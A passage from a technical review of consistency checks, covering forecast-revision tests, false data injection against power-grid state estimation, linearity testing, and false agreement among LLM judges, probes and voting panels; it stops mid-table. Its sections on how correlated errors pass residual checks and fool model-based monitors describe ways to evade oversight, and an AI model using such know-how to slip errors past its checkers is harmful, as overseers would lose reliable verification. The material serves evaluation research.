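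The usual test therefore averages the difference between movement and the reduction in uncertainty over many revisions on separate questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 settled questions that start at 50%. If one news story moves all 12 forecasts, they provide less evidence than 12 independent ones. In data from more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 political events, movement was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty. On a large sports betting market, the two were almost equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

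The test works on probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. For a forecast of a quantity, such as next month's rainfall, the tester also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster is, because a 50-millimetre change in the forecast may be far more unusual in some places than in others.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Both tests assume that the tester can read a forecast exactly. In practice, a model's forecast may be 62% on one run and 75% on the next, and a judge adds errors of its own. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the drop looks like a revision.

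Suppose a perfect reasoner's beliefs have a variance of 0.04 across questions, and each reading adds an independent error with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points). The error in the present reading raises b and lowers Δ by the same amount, so it contributes −0.01 to their covariance. The true beliefs contribute nothing. The measured slope is

−0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2.

The tester would conclude that a perfect reasoner overreacts. The movement test is biased in the same direction, because the two errors in each measured revision add 0.02 to the average squared revision. Averaging ten independent readings at each date would cut the error variance to 0.001 and the false slope to about −0.024. The tester can also take two separate readings at each date, using one to calculate the revision and the other as the predictor. The false covariance then disappears because the two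 readings' errors are unrelated.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct the slope without extra readings. They replace the present reading with the previous one in both parts of the formula:

M̃ = Cov(Δₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁).

The error in the previous reading appears in neither the present reading nor the next, so it drops out. The movement test estimates the added noise from successive revisions and subtracts it. Both corrections were checked on a simulated perfect reasoner with noisy readings. The ordinary slope was −0.035, and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

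They then studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that chose which chemical or biological experiments to run next. After each batch of results, a judge read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model gave to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination. Even after correction, slopes were negative and movement was too high, so the models overreacted to new data. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. Estimating beliefs from the models' choices instead of their reasoning gave similar results.

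He et al. found the opposite pattern, but their models only reasoned further, without receiving new results. Noise can't explain their positive slopes, since it pushes slopes down. The correction assumes that errors at successive steps are unrelated. If a judge misreads a model's style in a similar way for several steps and the effect gradually fades, the correction removes only part of the false overreaction.

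### Drift without new evidence

A model's beliefs sometimes change even though it has received no new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers visible. A model learns nothing about the world from its own answers, so its average probabilities should stay the same. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

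Starting the series with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift. It also raised Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50% to 78%, the same as when the question was asked only once. Additional training reduced the drift further. Kim and colleagues caution that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct, and that less drift didn't always mean better calibration. Testers can avoid this drift by using separate sessions.

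### Forecasters that pass without learning

A forecaster that never revises passes the slope test no matter how much evidence it ignores, because every Δ is zero and so the slope is zero. A model that raises every forecast by 5 points also has a slope of zero, but its average revision is 5 points, so a tester should check the average as well. Random revisions can also pass. If a forecaster moves up or down 5 points on a coin toss, starting each time from its latest forecast, its revisions average zero but are unrelated to the evidence.

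The movement test has similar gaps. A forecaster that never revises has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so it passes. The test also can't detect a bias in revisions that start at exactly 50%, where 2b − 1 is zero. Adding the final outcome as a last revision exposes some of these failures. If a forecaster always says 90% and the events happen 60% of the time, the last step has an average movement of 0.33 but reduces uncertainty by only 0.09. However, the outcome is a label and may arrive too late to be useful. Even with the outcome included, a forecaster can ignore all evidence about each day's weather and still pass by always giving a 30% chance of rain in a place where it rains on 30% of days. To catch such a forecaster, a tester can supply evidence that clearly matters, such as a radar image of an approaching storm, and check whether the forecast rises.

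## Why some errors pass every consistency check

Every consistency check shows only whether a set of outputs obeys a rule, so a wrong set that obeys it gets the same result as the correct set. For example, a forecaster who ignores all evidence can pass a test of forecast revisions, because forecasts that never change obey the test's rule.

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing. The probabilities of passing and failing must add up to 100%, so a check on their total catches a forecaster who gives 70% and 40%. It misses a forecaster who gives 70% and 30%, who is just as wrong about the bill passing, because the check detects errors only if they change the total. The first forecaster's errors are +20 and −10 points, which we can split into a visible part (+5 on each forecast) and a hidden part (+15 and −15) that leaves the total unchanged.

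Adding consistency rules reduces the number of wrong answers that can pass. But to exclude all of them, the rules would have to allow only one set of answers, and then the tester could work out the answers without the system.

### Sensor errors that leave no residual

Power companies run a consistency check on the meters in their grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the readings with the equation

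z = Hx + e,

where x lists the quantities the company wants to know, z lists the readings, H gives the effect of each quantity on each reading, and e is noise. There are more readings than unknown quantities, so the readings can contradict one another. A computer finds the estimate x̂ that fits them best and calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. If the residual is too large, at least one reading is probably bad.

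Now add an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any list of numbers. This is exactly how the readings would change if the true quantities changed by c, so the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

It is identical to the old one, however large c is.

Suppose two water pipes join into one. Meters A and B measure the flows in the first two pipes, and meter C measures the combined flow. The true flows in the first two are 10 and 20 litres a second.

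| Situation | Readings (A, B, C) | Estimated flows | Size of each residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 10.2, 19.9, 29.8 | 10.1, 19.8 | 0.1 |
| A reads 3 too high | 13.2, 19.9, 29.8 | 12.1, 18.8 | 1.1 |
| A and C both read 3 too high | 13.2, 19.9, 32.8 | 13.1, 19.8 | 0.1 |

One faulty meter makes the residuals eleven times as large. When two meters are faulty, the residuals return to normal, although the estimate for the first pipe is even further from the truth. The readings in the last row are what we would expect if the first pipe really carried 13 litres a second.

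Independent faults would rarely line up in this way, and extra meters make it even less likely. If two more meters measured the combined flow, both would need the same error as A and C for the fault to stay hidden. But extra meters don't help much if they all share a cause of error, such as a calibration mistake. The algebra is the same when people alter readings on purpose, which is the case Liu and colleagues studied.

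Verifying a reading by other means narrows the possibilities. If an engineer confirms that meter C is accurate, the fault in the last row can't occur, but A could still read 3 too high while B reads 3 too low. The engineer has to verify two of the three meters to rule out every hidden error, because there are two unknown flows.

### Slow drift inside a tracker's gate

A tracker's gate compares each measurement with a prediction based on earlier measurements, often from the same sensor. If the sensor's error grows slowly, the prediction shifts with it, so the error can pass the check.

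Suppose a filter estimates how far east a parked drone is. It takes one reading a second, moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each reading, and is designed for innovations with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A fault then makes the readings drift east by 0.1 metres a second. The estimate falls further behind the readings until the average innovation reaches 0.4 metres. Each update then moves the estimate by an average of 0.1 metres, which matches the drift, so the gap stops growing. It is far too small to trigger the gate. After an hour, the estimate is about 360 metres off.

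In this case, a tester could find the drift by averaging the innovations. After about 225 readings, the average would be three standard errors from zero, and the error would be roughly 22 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) instead recommends a moving average of the scaled squared innovations for each sensor, to expose slow degradation. That works well for growing noise, but this drift would raise the average only from 1 to 1.04, and detecting that change with the same confidence would take about three hours.

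Neither average detects the drift if the filter also estimates velocity, because the filter then treats the drift as real motion at 0.1 metres a second and its innovations average zero. Over time, the readings match those from an accurate sensor following a drone that really moves at that speed, so the error has the form Hc.

Even a sudden fault can trigger an alarm only briefly, so the end of an alarm doesn't mean that the fault has gone. In simulations for *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023), the residual jumped when a constant error appeared, then fell sharply although the error remained.

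A second source of information can limit how much drift a filter absorbs. In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin simulated an aircraft that combined satellite signals with its own motion sensors, and made the distance reading from one satellite drift at different speeds. At 2 metres a second, the innovation stood out clearly. At 0.2 metres a second or less, it never rose much above one or two standard deviations. Averaging the innovations over 10 and 30 minutes revealed a drift of 0.1 metres a second after about 25 minutes, when the reading was about 150 metres off. A drift of 0.5 metres a second took about 10 minutes to detect, but 40 minutes in another run with only three healthy satellites in view. Lee and O'Laughlin suspect that an even slower drift could go undetected for an hour when there are no spare satellites.

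*AMZ Driverless* (2019), which describes a driverless racing car, reports that a chi-square test caught isolated outliers flawlessly but detected sensor drift only after a long time, when the error was large. The paper adds a test that compares sensors measuring the same quantity and needs more than two of them to work well. This second test would miss a drift that affected all of those sensors equally.

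### Programs that obey the wrong formula

For some computer programs, mathematicians have worked out what passing a consistency check proves. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two results add up to the third. According to *Linear Consistency Testing*, they proved that a program that passes for a large share of pairs is close to a linear function. That function may not be the one the program was meant to compute.

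A program is meant to multiply a number by 3 and keep only the last digit of the result. A consistency check adds the program's answers for two digits and tests whether the last digit of that total matches its answer for the digits' sum. For 4, 5 and their sum, 9, the correct answers are 2, 5 and 7, which pass because 2 + 5 = 7. A faulty program that multiplies by 7 instead returns 8, 5 and 3, which also pass because 8 + 5 = 13, which ends in 3. The faulty program passes for every other pair of digits, as does a program that multiplies by any other whole number.

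There are only ten such functions, one for each multiplier from 0 to 9, and f(1) equals the multiplier. Knowing that f(1) should be 3 therefore excludes the other nine. Knowing that f(5) should be 5 is less useful. Every odd multiplier gives that value, so it can't distinguish 3 from 7.

Running the program once on the input 1 isn't enough, because it might return 3 there and multiply by 7 everywhere else. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld solve this with a neighbour test. The tester picks many random inputs z and checks that f(z + 1) is larger than f(z) by the known value, here 3. The program described above fails this test for nine of the ten digits.

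If a program is right on most inputs, the same rule can also correct its occasional mistakes. To calculate f(x), the user splits x at random into two numbers, runs the program on each, and adds the results. If the program is right on 80% of inputs, each total is right at least 60% of the time, so the most common total over many splits is almost certainly right. But according to course notes from UC Riverside, this procedure returns the linear function that the program encodes. If a program usually multiplies by 7 when it should multiply by 3, the procedure would make it multiply by 7 every time, which is more consistent but no closer to the intended function.

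Identifying a more complicated function requires more known values. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that a linear function of a string of bits has a separate coefficient for each bit, so identifying a function of 100 bits requires 100 suitable known values, just as finding the two unknown flows required two verified meters.

Sometimes the rule itself contains the known value. Warmbrand notes that ordinary multiplication doesn't need the neighbour test. Suppose a program should multiply numbers below 16 by 3, and the tester adds two inputs, subtracting 16 if the sum reaches 16. The inputs 10 and 9 add up to 19, which becomes 3. Subtracting 16 lowers the correct product by 3 × 16 = 48, so the tester adds 48 back in the rule, and the correct products satisfy 30 + 27 = 9 + 48. A program that multiplies by 6 returns 60, 54 and 18, and fails because 60 + 54 is not 18 + 48. The test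 catches this error because the tester used the correct multiplier to calculate the 48.

### Complement pairs and flips

Complement pairs, in which exactly one of two claims is true, have the same weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A language model that judges both claims can respond in four ways.

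| True claim | False claim | What a tester without labels can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Nothing |
| Rejects | Accepts (a flip) | Nothing |
| Accepts | Accepts | One verdict is wrong |
| Rejects | Rejects | One verdict is wrong |

People often use one model to check another and treat agreement as a sign that both are right. But both models can accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement. If both models accept two claims that contradict each other, they must both have accepted a false one. The share of contradictory pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues call this bound the consistency floor, and it can be calculated without labels.

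In their example, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor on false agreement is 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. The floor leaves out the other 4 pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim, which made its answers consistent. If only one model did so, the other contradicted itself, and a tester knows that the inconsistent model made an error but not that both models made the same one.

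The tester can also calculate a maximum, but it is rarely useful. Suppose the two models agree on only the true claim in another 80 pairs. They then accept a common claim in 90 pairs, and without labels any of those claims could be false. The tester knows only that the rate of false agreement is between 6% and 90%.

More analysis of the same verdicts can't narrow this range. Suppose both models accept claim A and reject claim B. They are both right if A is true and both wrong if B is true, but their verdicts, and any statistic calculated from them, are the same in either case. Gorbett and colleagues prove that both ends of the range are possible for any set of verdicts. To narrow it, a tester has to know or assume something about which claims are true.

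With labels, we can calculate how much of the false agreement comes from inaccuracy and how much from shared mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

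### False agreement in 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five sets of claims. They obtained verdicts in two ways. First, they asked the model whether a claim was true and accepted the claim if "yes" had a probability above 50%. Second, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled claims to predict truth from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

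When the models gave ordinary answers, pairs of them jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. This figure is inflated because many of the models lean towards "yes". When the researchers raised each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as its probe did, false agreement fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. With independent errors, the rates would have been 9.3% for answers and 5.4% for probes, so correlation added about 4 points to each. The comparison also favours the probes because only they learned from labelled examples.

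The bias towards "yes" raises the floor. If two models accept everything, their false agreement rate is 100% and so is the floor, but if they never contradict themselves, the floor is zero however many mistakes they share. A check can therefore look very effective because the models make the kind of error it detects. The table divides the false agreements on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, by whether the check could have revealed them. In the last column, one model contradicted itself and the other flipped its answer.

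| Source of the verdicts | Revealed by the floor | Both flipped | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, 50% threshold | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Answers, threshold raised to match the probe | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Probe trained on one claim of each pair | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Probe trained on both claims of each pair | 5% | 73% | 22% |

In the four datasets with complement pairs, the floor revealed 71% to 98% of false agreements in the ordinary answers, but only 30% to 78% after the researchers removed the bias.

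The last two rows suggest a problem with training a system to be consistent. Training this kind of probe on both claims of each pair taught it to give them opposite verdicts, and flips then made up a larger proportion of its shared errors. A second kind of probe showed the same pattern, and its revealed share fell from 62% to 37%. These are shares of the remaining errors, so they don't show whether the training made errors more or less common.

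Hidden errors can make up a large share of the claims two models agree on. With the bias removed, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted on three of the datasets were false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%. On the fourth, a set of simple facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words, less than 3% were false. Only that set has complements that are true logical opposites. The others rely on the dataset's own labels, which treat every film review, for example, as either positive or negative. If both claims in a pair could be true, accepting both would not prove an error.

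Pairing models from different developers' families didn't help much. It lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the second kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, according to the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation can increase false agreement if the models are less accurate. On BoolQ, that pair had a false agreement rate of 12.8%, about twice the best pair's 6.3%.

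### Ranking the claims that two models accept

Labels and activations contain information that the verdicts don't, so they can help find flips. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both probes accepted by how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC on new claims from its training dataset was 0.82 with one kind of probe and 0.73 with the other, but these fell to 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it hadn't seen. On the simple facts, reviewing the top-ranked 10% of claims found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had trained on similar claims, and 38% when it hadn't.

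Despite these averages, the detector did worse than chance for 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and unfamiliar dataset, with an AUROC as low as 0.11. A reviewer who followed the ranking in that worst case would generally have checked true claims before false ones.

Two simpler methods did about as well as the detector or better. One ranks each claim by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting it. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77. The other uses the more accurate kind of probe to re-rank the claims that the less accurate kind accepted, and reached 0.90 with labels from the same dataset. The detector also worked just as well with activations from one model as with both. The researchers therefore found no sign of a signal specific to shared errors, and the best way to find these errors was to judge each claim more accurately.

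### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Several methods do claim to estimate accuracy without labels. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, uses the pattern of agreement among several judges. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a simple version for yes/no questions. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of questions, they agree on a share

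a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

The tester can measure a, but the three error rates are unknown. If errors are independent, e₁₂ is e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three classifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. If the classifiers have the same error rate e and each pair agrees 68% of the time, then (1 − 2e)² = 0.36, so 1 − 2e = ±0.6 and e is either 20% or 80%. To rule out 80%, the tester must also assume that the classifiers do better than guessing.

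Now suppose the classifiers are still 80% accurate, but each pair is wrong together on 12% of questions instead of 4%. Agreement rises to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.24 = 84%. The same calculation gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.68 and an estimated accuracy of 91%. If the three classifiers made identical mistakes, they would always agree, and the estimate would be 100%.

Platanios and colleagues recognise that errors are usually dependent. Without the assumption of independence, three classifiers have seven unknown error rates (three individual, three for pairs and one for all three together), which is more than the equations can determine. They therefore choose the solution in which errors are as independent as possible. In experiments on two real datasets, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. In the example above, their method would still give 91%, because independent errors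 at that accuracy would produce the same agreement.

A later version by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) adds logical constraints between categories, such as the rule that nothing is both a city and an animal. This helps when shared mistakes break a constraint, but a shared wrong label that satisfies every constraint still counts as evidence of accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate their models' error rates without labels. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so the better model's estimated error rate should be an upper limit on their rate of false agreement. On film reviews, the actual rate of false agreement exceeded this limit for about two-thirds of model pairs. The method did better elsewhere, and on BoolQ the limit always held for the more accurate probes. But a tester without labels wouldn't know whether the limit held.

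### Using consistency to look for truth inside a model

Consistency has also served as a way to find what a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any labels. The researchers put a question to a model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations each time. The probe turns these into two numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻, which should represent the probability that each answer is right. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

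[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth obeys such rules and that few other features in a language model are likely to.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a probe can track any yes/no property of a question and incur zero penalty. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero, the lowest possible value. This probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" (14 letters) and "Are bats birds?" (12 letters).

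A second proof starts from any trained probe and, for any set of questions, replaces each question's two probabilities with 1 minus their values. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions, but the penalty stays the same under a slightly corrected version of the formula. The reversed answers are flips, which complement pairs can't reveal for the same reason.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but training might still favour probes that track the truth. To test this, the researchers added distractions to film reviews and trained probes on activations from the model Chinchilla. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many identified the random word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted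 her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But a probe could get the same result by detecting whether her answer matched the one at the end of the prompt, so the probes may not have been tracking her beliefs.

In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies but answered well on other topics. A standard method that looks for the direction in which activations vary most, and ignores the consistency rule, made similar predictions in the researchers' tests. This suggests that contrast-consistent search works when truth happens to be the most prominent feature, and that the consistency rule contributes little.

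Choosing the most consistent probe can make results worse. Gorbett and colleagues found that some probes gave nearly 1 to every prompt ending in "Yes" and nearly 0 to every prompt ending in "No". Such a probe does not measure whether an answer is true, but its penalty was around 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for probes that tracked the truth. The original method is meant to prevent this by subtracting the average activation for each ending. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) goes further by grouping the activations before normalising them, to remove other prominent features. This may remove known distractions, but any remaining feature can still satisfy the consistency rule.

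A few labels can show whether a probe gives the truth or its opposite. Both are equally consistent, so Burns and colleagues assumed that they could tell which was which, and used labels to do so in their tests. But a probe that follows Alice also agrees with the truth whenever she is right, so ruling it out requires labels on questions she gets wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules would solve the problem. Representing what different groups and famous individuals believe helps a language model predict what people will write, and those beliefs can be consistent too. A probe that followed a medieval astronomer's beliefs would classify "the Sun goes round the Earth" as true and "the Earth goes round the Sun" as false, and its answers to most related questions would be consistent with these.

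## How often models repeat or share the same error

Researchers can't use consistency checks to count the errors that pass them. To measure how common those errors are, they take questions with known answers and look at which wrong answers stay the same when they repeat a question, reword it or give it to another model.

### One model, several versions of each question

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks, asking each question in several equivalent versions. They use the term prompt multiplicity for the pattern described in the opening section, where many individual answers change but overall accuracy hardly does. For each question, they calculated the chance that a model gives the same answer to two randomly chosen versions. They class the answer as stable if this chance is at least 80%, which with ten versions means that at most one answer can differ from the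 rest. They class all other answers as random, including correct ones, because another version of the question could have produced an error.

The models had similar accuracy on two benchmarks but made different kinds of errors. Most wrong answers were stable on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, while many more were random on the medical questions in Med-HALT. For the largest model in each of six families, the answer changed between versions of the prompt for 17% to 23% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 31% to 61% of Med-HALT questions. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned widespread myths from the web but were often guessing about medicine. The test may also have widened the gap, because the Med-HALT versions shuffled the answer options, while the TruthfulQA versions only shuffled the worked examples before the question, which probably affects the answers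 less.

The researchers then tested four error detectors, including one modelled on SelfCheckGPT, on three of the benchmarks. They checked whether each detector's average score differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable and random ones. The difference between stable and random answers was significant in 11 of the 12 tests, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only 6, and in none of those on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors find inconsistency rather than incorrectness. That is slightly too strong, because scores did differ between right and wrong answers in half the tests. The researchers also acknowledge that comparing averages can understate how well a detector works on individual answers.

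Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages corrected many errors. It also turned some stable errors into random ones, because each version of a question could retrieve a different passage. A paraphrase check could then catch those errors.

### Fifty answers to the same question

Ding collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question. The 53 people who ran the tests wrote their own prompts. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark, questions with higher self-consistency were more likely to have a correct majority answer, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

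The correlation was lowest for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on GPQA. Out of every 100 results, about 77 had at least 80% agreement, and 37 of those majority answers were wrong (48%). Of the other 23, about 15 were wrong. Accepting only high-agreement answers would therefore lower the error rate from 52% to just 48%. The same rule works better for GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate falls from 48% to 36%, or from 42% to 28% if the model reasons step by step before answering.

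On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it. Usually only two or three people tested each question, but their prompts differed, so these errors didn't depend on one wording of the instructions.

### Errors that survive resampling

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked small open models 22,267 factual questions and picked out the confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They then sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral 7B repeated 68% of these errors and Qwen3-8B repeated 72%. The correct answer appeared in about 6% to 7% of the new samples. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the share of repeated errors to between 44% and 50%, but the correct answer still appeared in only 11% to 12% of samples.

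The researchers tested whether self-consistency could find these errors by mixing 500 of them with 500 correct answers that had the same high probability. The AUROC was 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A measure of how widely the model's final layer spread its probability over possible words did somewhat better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but it requires access to the model's internals.

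The way the test selected answers explains much of self-consistency's failure. The test compared errors chosen for being stable with correct answers chosen the same way. If the tokens of a three-token answer have an average probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 86%, so repeated sampling will usually reproduce it whether it is right or wrong. These confident errors made up only 11% of Mistral 7B's errors and 13% of Qwen3-8B's, and self-consistency could still have found many of the others.

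A model can repeat an error on a question it is able to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first found questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters reliably answered correctly when asked directly. When they asked the same questions in other ordinary prompts, the models gave wrong answers with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases. Sampling again from one of the prompts that led to an error would probably have repeated it, while asking the question directly would have contradicted it.

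### Why the results differ so much

Repeated questioning worked much better in some studies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sampled five answers to each question from GPT-5 nano and found that self-consistency separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

Ding's correlations need converting before we can compare them with these figures. If few questions tie on self-consistency, a rank correlation ρ with an outcome that is right on a share p of questions corresponds to an AUROC of about

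0.5 + ρ / √(12p(1 − p)).

GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time on GPQA, and its correlation of 0.20 there becomes about 0.62. GPT-4.1 mini was right 32% of the time on AIME, and its correlation of 0.59 there becomes about 0.87. Ties would lower both resulting values somewhat.

| Model and questions | Answers compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, general knowledge and school mathematics | All | 0.90 |
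| GPT-4.1 mini, AIME | All | about 0.87 |
| Older open models, short factual questions and others | All | 0.79 on average |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | All | about 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, factual questions | Only those with a probability of at least 95% | 0.54 and 0.52 |

The answer format probably makes a large difference, as with the statistics questions in the tests of added context. A wrong AIME answer can be any of about a thousand numbers, whereas a GPQA question has only three wrong options. The model matters too, since GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA but slightly less accurate. The last row is low mainly because the researchers had already removed the uncertain answers, which are the easiest to find with self-consistency.

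Even a weak signal can save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree. The rule used 60% fewer samples than taking all 50 and had the same error rate.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Asking a second model might expose an error that the first one always repeats, but not if both models make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Both figures are lower because most questions on this leaderboard have ten options.

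Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is higher than the 60%, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the paper doesn't define the average precisely. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%.

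The 15 models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. That beat 11 of the models and the average of 74.6%, but not the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. However, someone without labels wouldn't know which model was best, so the vote could be a sensible choice for them.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. The figure is therefore no evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answers.

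### Panels of judges

People often have several models grade an answer and accept the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the extra judges add. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their verdicts on 1,000 sentence pairs were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent judges:

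n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, so the share of judges who are wrong varies from item to item about as much as it would with two independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and gave the same wrong verdict on 29, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority was wrong more often when the judges disagreed, on 37% of the other 681 pairs. Flagging every disagreement would have caught 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have required reviewing more than two-thirds of the pairs.

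Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because people also disagreed about many of these sentences. But n rose only to 2.7 when Kohli restricted the data to pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 2.0 on RewardBench, where each question has a fixed correct answer. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge on the main dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points less accurate on the other three.

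Other panels had similar limits. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel's vote can be useful even when it is worth only a few independent judges.

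### When every model fails

If every model answers a question incorrectly, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right. Chen calls the share of such questions the co-failure rate. Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes/no questions, and the table lists the models that fail each one.

| Question | First set of errors | Second set of errors |
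|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

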